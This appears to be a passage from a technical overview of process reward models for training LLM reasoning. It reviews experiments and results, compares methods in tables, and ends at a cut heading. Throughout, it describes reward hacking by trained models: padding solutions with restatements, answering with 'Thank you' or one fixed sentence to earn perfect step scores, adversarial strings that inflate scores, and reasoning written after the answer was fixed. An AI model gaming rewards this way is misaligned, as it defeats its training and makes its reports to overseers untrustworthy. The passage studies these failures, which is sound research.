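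If all eight solutions fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. This is common on hard problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got only wrong answers on 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. Step scores could help with both difficulties, since they distinguish between steps and still vary when every answer is wrong.

### Why a sum pays for padding

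The obvious way to use step scores is to add them up, perhaps with a bonus for the right answer. The table gives an example with invented scores and a bonus of 5.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum plus bonus | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in 4 steps | 0.9 each | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| The same with 10 restatements added | 0.9 each | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 restatements, then a wrong answer | 0.9 each, then 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
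| One harmless remark and no answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When step scores are summed, padding doubles the reward of the correct solution and lifts a wrong solution above the unpadded correct one, despite the bonus. This can happen even if the reward model judges the validity of every step correctly, because restating the leaflet is a correct step.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially solved 24.9% of MATH problems. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6%. When they added scores from a process reward model, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and later dropped further. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and received a total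 return of 146. Later in training, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem because restatements can raise an average too. *ScalePRM* reports that models broke simple operations into more and more pieces when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. Under another scheme, models learned to put the whole solution in one step instead.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so steps above the threshold get no reward and steps below it get a negative one. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and ignores the last step, which the answer reward covers. If a four-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The third step keeps its full score because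 the last step is ignored. The total always equals the first step's score, so extra steps can't raise it.

The two repairs stopped the damage, but the gains were too small to be a strong reason for using step scores. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on answers alone. On the strongest model tested, which already solved 83.3% of the problems, the gain was under 0.1 points.

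DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, reached a similar view in January 2025. Its report on the reasoning model R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers objected that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge, since automatic labels might not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. They also thought a learned reward model would inevitably lead to reward hacking, and that retraining it would take extra resources and complicate training. They still considered such models good at ranking finished solutions. R1 instead learned from rewards that a program could check.

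One response has been to drop the learned model and estimate step rewards from sampled solutions and their outcomes. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes such methods as less susceptible to reward hacking than learned ones. They still require a way to check the outcome.

### Rewarding the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept the learned reward model and attributed the problem to summing step scores. Solutions are often chosen by their lowest step score, so Cheng and colleagues used that score in training too. Their method, PURE, gives the worst step and every step before it a return equal to the worst step's score, and gives later steps a return of 0.

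They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with a reward model that gives wrong steps negative scores. When they used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. One of their examples suggests why. The solution begins with three planning steps, which score well, and continues with calculations, some of them wrong. The sum makes the planning more likely and the calculations less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead makes every step of the same solution less likely, with the largest decrease for the first wrong step.

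| Training reward | Average on five mathematics tests | AMC23 alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| Minimum step score, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 82.5% |

The third row is good evidence that step scores alone can teach a model something, and training reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps required with answer rewards. The lead in the last row is less convincing because nearly all of it comes from AMC23.

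The minimum also has a weakness, shown in the last row of the invented table. Each real step risks a low score, so the safest solution contains nothing that could be wrong. In every run that used step scores alone, the policy eventually learned to exploit this. In one run, after about 270 training steps, it began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the scores couldn't reflect that no solution followed.

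Checking a few answers prevented this, but answer checks can fail too. In a run with double weight on the step scores, the policy started to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates.

### Full marks and almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues, who ran the altered-question tests described earlier, also used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with step scores as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from a small Skywork reward model. In the other, it was the lowest step score from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter reward model.

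With the Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate, flawed solutions. With the Qwen model, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Its lowest step score was perfect because the sentence contains no error.

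To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to the 2025 AIME problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average before training and 0.641 after it, and rewording the later solutions lowered their average to 0.472. Rewording removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395), which the researchers attributed to style. The other 57% could reflect longer solutions or a more orderly layout rather than better reasoning, since rewording may preserve both. Accuracy hardly changed.

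This experiment shows how badly training on step scores can go, but its conditions were too harsh to show what usually happens. A model this small can solve almost no AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its score by reasoning better. Cheng and colleagues used larger models and easier problems, and their policies improved a good deal before the reward hacking began.

It also shows that a reward model can withstand one kind of attack and fail under another. Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the small Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The attack failed on the Qwen model, whose average fell from 0.287 to 0.245. But ordinary training on the Qwen model's scores produced an innocuous-looking sentence that defeated it completely.

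### Training against a known truth

In most experiments, researchers can compare step scores only with final answers or another imperfect judge. For *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues built a task in which a program can compute the correct score for an explanation.

The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by a software agent. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role, how they logged in and whether the message contains personal data. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a program to check them all. A group of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if leaving out any feature would break that guarantee.

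A program lists the features that an explanation cites. Precision is the share of those features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is how much of a minimal reason the explanation covers. The true score is the harmonic mean of the two, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. If an explanation cites eight features and three of them form the whole reason, recall is 1, precision is 3/8, and the score is 0.55.

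Arunkumar and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether the explanation is right about the rules, not process faithfulness. The score also applies to the whole explanation, so the experiment tests rewards for reasons more than rewards for separate steps.

The researchers then made seven flawed versions of the score and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each, while the exact program measured the true score. They also audited each version on explanations written to a template. Selection error is the chance that a version rates the worse of two explanations higher, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Two results in a table entry come from two separate runs.

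| Training reward | Selection error | Average bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Misreads whether each feature is cited 15% of the time | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
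| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.036 | Too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Has a language model list the cited features | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average, but training on the sufficiency check lowered it. The check can't detect padding, since adding features to a sufficient group leaves it sufficient. At the end of the first run, the check's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features, up from 6.0 to 7.5 on average, but its explanations got slightly shorter, so a length limit wouldn't have prevented the padding.

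Checking only the decision failed for another reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all the explanations in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but its task was easy. It only listed the features that an explanation mentioned, and a program with the true rules did the scoring. The result comes from a single run and is weak evidence about any judge that must decide itself whether a step is right.

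Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the audit can predict the effects of training, and that overly generous rewards do more damage than overly strict ones. The first claim fits the table fairly well, although they ran that version of the audit after these training runs. On the second claim, generous rewards look worse only after an adjustment for how many training steps produced an update. Random misreading did about as much harm as the recall-only reward, with the same selection error.

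The team repeated the experiment with different software, two model families and several other changes. The sufficiency check again reduced the true score in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and the policy cited more features every time. The outdated rules and the merged features again did little harm. The size of the damage did not replicate, averaging 0.218 in the original runs but ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. None of the explanations the researchers tested, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, accounted for the difference. Generous rewards again did more damage after the adjustment, but the estimate of how much more ranged from no difference to about ten times.

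The experiments also included 14 real access policies. Training on these taught the models little because the task was too easy, so it couldn't confirm the damage seen with the artificial rules. When models trained on the artificial rules explained decisions under five of the real policies, the one that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest average score, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every feature, which lowers precision only slightly when most features matter. Even a correctly computed score can favour padding if it weights precision and recall wrongly for the task.

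### Accepting fewer wrong steps

One remedy is a stricter reward model. Agrawal and colleagues, in the paper that compared generative reward models with the Qwen team's, argue that accepting a wrong solution is worse than rejecting a right one. They prove this for best-of-N selection with a reward model that only passes or fails solutions. If a share p of solutions is right and the reward model passes every right one and a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of selecting a right solution approaches

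p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of samples grows. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the limit is 45%, however many solutions you sample. Cutting α to 0.1 raises it to 71%. If the reward model instead rejects some right solutions but never passes a wrong one, more samples eventually make up for it.

Their training method, PRISM, uses pairs of possible next steps that follow the same beginning, one right and one wrong. The loss is

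L = −log σ(score of right step − score of wrong step)

where σ turns the gap into a probability. It falls as the right step pulls ahead, whereas ordinary training judges each step separately and sees far more correct steps than wrong ones. About 26,000 pairs came from the human labels in PRM800K. Using later steps of a solution as wrong next steps brought the total to around 220,000. Training starts with the pairs that the model finds easiest to tell apart.

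On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the Qwen team's reward model accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on PRISM's scores reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original reward model. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and fell slightly on two harder test sets.

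That is a clear improvement on a very poor baseline. *VeriGate*, which shares two authors with the PRISM paper, reports the same baseline figures, along with a score of 71.1% on GSM8K for a policy trained on right answers alone. On this evidence, a much stricter reward model closed little more than a quarter of the gap between the baseline and that score.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

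VeriGate uses step scores only when all of a group's answers are wrong. If some are right and others wrong, the policy learns from the answers alone, as in ordinary GRPO. When step scores are used, each step's return is the sum of its own score and all later ones, and the method compares this return with the average for all steps in the group. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

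| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (GRPO) | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step returns on every problem | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the gate. Adding it to the plain product brings the GSM8K score back up from 31.2% to 71.0%. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate's average relative gain over GRPO was about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the average score over six tests rose by 3.0 and 1.6, respectively, and more than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from AMC. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no step scores, gained 1.8 points.

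The researchers also prove that raising or rescaling all the returns for a problem in the same way leaves the advantages unchanged, so a trick that raises every solution's returns equally has no effect. But padding raises some solutions' returns more than others. Suppose a group contains two wrong solutions, one with three steps and one with six, and every step scores 0.9. The first step's return is 2.7 in the short solution and 5.4 in the long one, and the average return over all nine steps is 2.7. The first step therefore gets a positive advantage in the long solution and zero advantage in the short one. The gate limits how often this matters, but the effect matters most on problems that the policy never solves.

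On a set of such problems, VeriGate avoided the worst of the reward hacking but did not make the policy more accurate. The policy trained on the product of step scores scored 0.51 on the Qwen reward model used in its training, but 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's reward model, which was not. VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both policies answered under 2% of the problems correctly. Agrawal and colleagues take VeriGate's scores as a sign of better reasoning, which is plausible but relies on scores from another process reward model.

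Another way to limit the influence of step scores is to phase them out during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos, with a process reward for their conduct along the way and an outcome reward for the result. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. Fading out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The average result across three types of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on the outcome reward alone, so the process reward added little here either.

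*Cliff* (2026) rewards the part of a solution before its first mistake and calculates how large that reward can safely be. Suppose each token in a correct solution receives a reward of 1, and each token before the first mistake in a wrong solution receives λ. Correct solutions in the experiments were about 30% of the maximum length, so a wrong solution that made no mistake until near that maximum could receive more total reward than a correct one unless λ was below 0.3. The main experiments set λ to 0, which also stops a wrong solution from gaining reward by lengthening the part before its mistake. *Cliff* notes that such lengthening is harmful only if the extra text is padding, because the method is meant to reward real reasoning that gets further before it fails. The method relies on the judge that finds the first mistake to tell the two apart.

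## Rewards that check steps against the context

Most of the reward models in those training experiments were trained on mathematics problems, where the context is a question a few lines long. When a model has to answer from documents, its reward can also depend on whether each step agrees with them. This check should catch the false box size in chain B, but the missing age rule in chain C is harder to catch.

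### Rewarding the share of faithful steps

Pham and colleagues tested such a reward by training Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, using the data behind their GRACE benchmark. A solution lost a point if it lacked a numbered step or a final answer, and gained between 0 and 1 depending on how closely the words of its answer matched those of the correct one. In some runs it also gained points equal to the share of its steps that a process reward model labelled faithful, so three faithful steps out of four added 0.75. The reward model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on GRACE's training set.

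Two larger language models then judged the steps that the trained models wrote. All the scores below are out of 100.

| Policy model | Training reward | Answers, exam questions | Answers, Wikipedia questions | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answers only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answers and faithful steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
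| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answers only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answers and faithful steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answers only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answers and faithful steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Training the smallest model on answers alone more than doubled its score on the Wikipedia questions, but its judged faithfulness fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the process reward raised faithfulness to 74.6 and slightly improved the answers. The 8B model followed the same pattern with smaller changes, but the 4B model's faithfulness rose a little even when it was trained on answers alone, so answer rewards don't always make reasoning less faithful. The process reward raised faithfulness by about 10 points for the smallest model but only 0.6 to 3 points for the others.

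No person scored these steps. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two judges, had also helped label the reward model's training data, as had a Gemma 4 model. The policies may therefore have learned the judges' preferences to some extent, and agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with a judge that had no part in the labeling.

Padding can raise this reward, as it can other averages of step scores. If two of chain B's four steps count as faithful, copying in four true sentences from the leaflet would raise the reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

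### A point for every supported sentence

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found this kind of padding when they rewarded sentences one by one. The small reasoning models they studied gave answers that were far more faithful than their reasoning. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about news articles, a language-model judge rated 67% of its answers faithful to the article. Only 6% of its chains had no unfaithful sentences. Counting only the sentences that most affected the answer raised that figure to 39%.

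To test whether faulty sentences in reasoning that reaches the right answer cause harm, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions aimed at the same mistakes. The small model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. That percentage is hard to interpret because GPT-5.2 was told to write misleading questions, and the researchers kept the most damaging of five candidates each time. Someone could exploit these mistakes, but the test doesn't measure how often they cause problems in ordinary use.

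If the final answer is wrong, the whole chain gets a reward of −1. If it is right, a classifier called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence with the context, and the sentence gets +1 if the context supports it and −1 if not. On 200 hand-labelled responses, the classifier had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%.

Training also uses resampling. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the chain there and has the model write a new continuation from the supported part. Both versions go into training, so the model can learn from a better and a worse continuation of the same beginning.

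The +1 for supported sentences encouraged the model to write more of them. One question asked which film's director was born earlier, *Wild City* or *Codine*. The model repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*. It mentioned that Lam was born in 1955 and gave Colpi's dates as 1921 to 2006, though it described these as the years he was active, and it never compared when the two directors were born.

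Nie and colleagues responded with what they call an information-gain penalty. For each sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence, its anchor. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the classifier accepts the new sentence, that sentence counts as redundant and loses 0.2 for every redundant sentence with the same anchor so far, including itself. The first repetition gets 0.8 instead of 1, the second 0.6, and the fifth 0. A separate penalty covers repeated word sequences.

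The information-gain penalty doesn't discourage every redundant or irrelevant sentence. If each paraphrase most closely resembles the one before it, the anchor keeps changing and the deduction stays at 0.2. The penalty also can't reduce a sentence's reward below zero, while training compares that reward with the average for all the text sampled on the same question. If half of that text belongs to wrong answers and gets −1, and the other half averages 0.6, the overall average is −0.2. A redundant sentence with a reward of 0 then has an advantage of 0.2, so training makes it more likely. A new but irrelevant fact, such as the title of another film by Lam, doesn't count as redundant under this definition.

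The method nevertheless improved all three models that the researchers trained. The table gives averages over five sets of questions about supplied text.

| Model | Training | Faithful answers | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | Answers only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | Sentence rewards and resampling | 79.8% | 62.3 |
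| Qwen3, 0.6B | None | 81.3% | 60.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Answers only | 80.0% | 63.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Sentence rewards and resampling | 83.5% | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Answers only | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Sentence rewards and resampling | 91.5% | 73.7 |

Rewarding the DeepSeek model for right answers lowered its answer score by six points, which suggests that something went wrong in those runs. The lead of more than 23 points over them is probably inflated. The comparisons with the Qwen models look more normal, with a lead of 1 to 4 points.

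Resampling contributed much more than the information-gain penalty. Removing resampling lowered the DeepSeek model's answer faithfulness by 12.6 points and its answer score by 8.0, while removing the penalty lowered them by 1.9 and 1.2.

The reasoning also became more faithful. On the news questions, the share of unfaithful sentences in chains with right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for the larger Qwen model. Under answer-only training, the DeepSeek model produced fewer and fewer chains that were faithful throughout. This decline fits the result for the smallest GRACE model, but chain length may explain part of it, because answer-only training produced about three times as many tokens per sample and a longer chain has more chances to include an unfaithful sentence.

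### Refusals and required evidence

Under this reward, a model that declines to answer gets −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, treat the two differently. (Nie and colleagues also named their method FaithRL, but it is a separate one.) Gui's team trained on a version of MuSiQue that includes questions the supplied documents can't answer, for which the right response is "I don't know". The rewards depend on how the model performed before training, when it was right on a share x of the questions and gave a wrong answer on a share y:

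| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, or "I don't know" when the documents lack the answer | y |
| "I don't know" when the documents contain the answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −x |

Suppose the documents do contain the answer and the model has a probability p of getting it right. Answering has an expected reward of py − (1 − p)x, and declining has a reward of 0, so answering pays only if

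p > x / (x + y)

Qwen2.5-7B started at 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong on MuSiQue, so it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 78%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 54.1% and 32.8%, the threshold is 62%. A model that starts with a lower ratio of wrong to right answers therefore has to be more confident before it answers. The threshold stays fixed as the model improves because x and y come from the untrained model.

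The other part of the method decides which steps get the credit or blame. Llama 3.3 70B compares each sentence with a list of facts the question requires. For a question about when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, the two facts are that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. A true sentence about some other song fails, although Nie's classifier would accept it if the documents supported it. Only the steps that pass get credit if a solution did better than its group's average, and only the steps that fail get a penalty if it did worse.

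This reward checks which evidence a step uses but doesn't judge its logic, so a bad inference from the required facts can pass. Gui and colleagues chose this check partly because it is simpler than judging logic.

They report that, averaged over three benchmarks, their method cut Qwen's rate of wrong answers from 14.4% under ordinary GRPO to 7.3%, while the share of correct responses hardly changed, at 82.4% compared with 82.8%. But half of the test questions were unanswerable, and the share of correct responses rose on one half of the questions and fell on the other.

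| Model | Training | Answerable questions, right | Answerable questions, wrong | Unanswerable questions, correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FaithRL | 70.7% | 8.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary GRPO | 80.2% | 13.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FaithRL | 77.0% | 11.3% | 91.7% |

Qwen correctly answered 7.5 points fewer of the answerable questions, but it also gave about half as many wrong answers to them. The overall average doesn't show this tradeoff, which many users would accept, particularly if they can't check the answers themselves.

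Most of the fall in wrong answers came from the refusal reward, which by itself brought Qwen's wrong-answer rate down to 8.8%. Adding the step check lowered that rate by another 1.5 points and raised the share of correct responses by 2.6 points. During training, the share of steps that used only the required evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, as expected, since the step credit rewards such steps.

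Gui and colleagues also tested the Qwen model on mathematics, which this training hadn't included. It solved 86.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 72.3% after ordinary GRPO. They don't give a score for the model before training, so part of the gap could come from ordinary GRPO making the model worse at mathematics.

The method depends on lists of required evidence, which MuSiQue provides because its questions were built from simpler ones. Most documents come without such a list.

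### Steps checked by a mathematics tool

In mathematics, software can replace some of the judgement. In *GroundedPRM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Wolfram Alpha, a program that solves equations and checks calculations, to label training data for a process reward model. Suppose a problem gives x + y = 20 and 60x − 30y = 660, and the result of one step is x = 14. Wolfram Alpha solves the two equations and returns x = 14 and y = 6, so the step passes.

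A step's label also depends on what comes after it. The method samples the rest of the solution, checks those steps with the tool and compares the final answer with the key. Each check gives +1 or −1. The score of step i is

own check + weighted average of the later checks + β × answer check

where β sets how much the answer counts. A positive total makes the step a correct example and a negative total makes it a wrong one. The program builds a tree of alternative solutions, adding three possible next steps at a time, and returns most often to the branches that have scored well.

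Combining the signals can cause a step to count as correct even though the tool rejected it. With equal weights and β = 1, a step that fails its own check starts at −1, but if all the later steps pass and the answer is right, its total is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. A later filter removes examples whose explanation conflicts with the label, which may catch some of these cases.

A language model interprets the tool's response and decides whether it is relevant to the step, so the labels can still contain that model's mistakes.

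With about 40,000 labelled samples, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 39.7 on ProcessBench. Among the models it was compared with, the best one trained on automatic labels scored 31.5, using more than ten times as much data. A comparable model trained on the same number of human-labelled samples from PRM800K scored 39.0. The Qwen team had scored much higher with the larger human-labelled set, so the method's advantage is that it needs less data, not that it achieves the highest score.

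| Training or use | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Tool checks and final answers | 39.7 |
| Tool checks only | 35.0 |
| Final answers only | 1.7 |
| Both signals, but no written explanation before the verdict | 28.8 |

The score of 1.7 is too low to be a fair measure of signals based on final answers in general. A score near zero means the model failed almost completely on either the flawed solutions or the flawless ones. Math-Shepherd, whose labels also come from final answers, scored far higher.

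Zhang and colleagues illustrate the value of the answer signal with a step about the greatest common factor of 180 and 168. The step writes 168 as 2³ × 7, leaving out a factor of 3, and concludes that the greatest common factor is 252. A model trained on tool checks alone accepted this, while the full version found the correct value, 12. This omission is easier to catch than the one in chain C because the step is false as written, since 2³ × 7 is 56.

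When the model guided a search by choosing the best of eight candidates for each next step, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 42.4%, compared with 40.3% for a single attempt. More than half of the gain came from three extra problems on one small test, AMC23. The researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work, so these experiments don't show how reliable the scores would be for a policy trained to raise them.

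### Judging the move from one step to the next

*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to make step scoring work in subjects such as law and history, where mathematics tools don't help, by focusing on how one step leads to the next. Its reward model takes the question, the previous step and the current step, and predicts whether the move between the two steps is sound. The "context" in its name doesn't refer to a supplied document.

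The labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which re-examined about 84,000 chains from VersaPRM, an earlier reward model for many subjects. A step is bad if it is incorrect, reflects a misunderstanding of the problem or its goal, contains a logical fallacy or leads in an irrelevant direction. The new labels mark an error in 24.7% of the chains that the old ones had marked entirely correct, so they are stricter, though not necessarily more accurate.

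All steps after the first bad one are also labeled bad, which fits poorly with such a narrow view. Suppose the mistake is in step 2 and the model is judging step 5. It sees only steps 4 and 5, and step 5 may follow correctly from step 4, but it is still labeled bad. Unless the question reveals the mistake, the model cannot learn why.

ContextPRM still performed well outside mathematics. The test had 2,063 multiple-choice questions, each with 128 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In nine subjects far from mathematics, including law, history and philosophy, weighted voting with ContextPRM's scores beat a plain majority vote by 6.5 points. The gain was 2.2 points with VersaPRM's scores and about 0.5 points with scores from reward models for mathematics.

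Most of this gain required both changes. The narrower view and the new labels each added only about half a point to VersaPRM's result alone. The combination lowered the score by 2.2 points on mathematics questions, where a step often depends on a result from several lines earlier.

### Premises taken from an image

A model can also misread an image. *Grounding the Score* uses explicit visual premise verification, which compares what the reasoning assumes about an image with constraints extracted from the image itself. If Mrs Ito's leaflet were a photograph and the reasoning assumed a box of 24 tablets, extracting "28 tablets" from the photograph would reveal the conflict.

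The comparison depends on the second reading being accurate, though. If a crease in the paper makes the 28 look like 24, both readings may contain the same error and agree. Chain C contains no misreadings, so comparing its premises with the photograph would show no discrepancy.

### The tablet chains under these checks

None of these experiments used the tablet problem, but we can make a fair guess from their designs about the result each step check would give on it, before any check of the final answer.

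| Step check | What it compares the step with | False box size in B and D | Missing age rule in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Leaflet, question and chain | Should reject it | May reject the last step for ignoring a rule |
| Nie and colleagues | Leaflet | Should reject it | Likely to miss it |
| Gui and colleagues | List of required evidence | Should reject it | Accepts every step |
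| Zhang and colleagues | Result from a mathematics tool | The tool can't check it | The tool accepts the division |
| *ContextPRM* | Question and previous step | Can reject it if the question includes the leaflet | May reject the last step for misunderstanding the question |

A check against the leaflet works well for the misread box, and is particularly useful for chain D, which passes an answer check. Under Nie's reward, the false box size in D would get −1 even though the answer is right. Under Gui's, it would get no credit. GroundedPRM could instead give it a positive label, because 56 / 4 = 14 is correct arithmetic and the right answer adds to the score of every step.

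Checking one sentence at a time against the leaflet can even favour chain C over the correct chain A. Unlike C, A includes the sentence "Mrs Ito is over 65, so she takes half of that, 2 a day." Her age is in the question, and "that" refers to the previous sentence, but the classifier in Nie's reward formula receives only the context and the current sentence. If the context is just the leaflet, the classifier could reasonably classify the one sentence that applies the age rule as unsupported.

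In Nie's method, this doesn't help chain C because the answer check finds that 7 days is wrong and gives the whole chain −1. In Gui's method, chain C would score below its group's average, but its steps would not be penalized because each uses only required evidence. The proof behind the method treats such a chain as good reasoning that happened to fail at the end. The model would have to learn the age rule from other samples in the group that applied it and got credit for doing so.

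Gui and colleagues' overall goal excludes chain C, because they count a chain as faithful only if it uses exactly the required evidence. Their step check, however, tests only that a step uses nothing outside the list of required evidence. Testing whether the chain also covers the whole list would expose the missing rule. It wouldn't guarantee a right answer, since 27% of the untrained Qwen model's chains that used all the required evidence still failed to reach one. The test would also need the list, which Mrs Ito's leaflet doesn't supply.

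## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Comparing chain A with the leaflet shows that its account of Mrs Ito's tablets is correct, but not whether the model worked through the steps or settled on 14 days first and wrote the steps afterwards. A reward computed from the text must give the same score in both cases, because the text is the same. More labels or a larger reward model wouldn't change this, and neither would a reward that checks the steps against the context, since the leaflet is also the same.

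Such pairs are easy to make. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected genuine reasoning by asking a model to solve problems step by step and keeping the chains that reached the right answer. To get justifications, it gave the model the right answer and asked for convincing steps that led to that answer.

Sound reasoning supports its conclusion however the model found it, so someone who only wants to know how long the box lasts may not care whether the written steps produced the answer. This matters to someone who wants to predict what the model will do with the next leaflet, or to know whether something the model never mentioned decided the answer. It also matters for OpenAI's safety argument, which assumed that the model used the approved reasoning.

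### Four combinations

A chain can have context faithfulness, meaning its claims come from the supplied material, without process faithfulness, and vice versa.

| Faithful to the context | Faithful to the process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model gets 14 days by carrying out the steps of chain A. |
| Yes | No | The model recalls 14 from a similar question in its training data, then writes chain A. |
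| No | Yes | The model takes the box to hold 24 tablets, divides by 2 and answers 12, as chain B records. |
| No | No | The user mentions that a friend's box lasted 14 days. The model adopts that figure and writes chain D, with a box of 56 tablets to make the division come out right. |

Checking against the leaflet distinguishes the first two rows from the last two. Distinguishing the first row from the second requires an experiment on the model, such as changing a step to see whether the answer changes. In the last row, changing 56 to 28 should change the answer from 14 to 7, but the answer will stay 14 if the model had already determined it.

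Nwadike and colleagues cite an argument that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. For instance, the friend's 14 days might lead the model to write 56, which might then determine the answer. The written steps would have produced the answer but left out the reason for their false premise.

### Cutting the reasoning short

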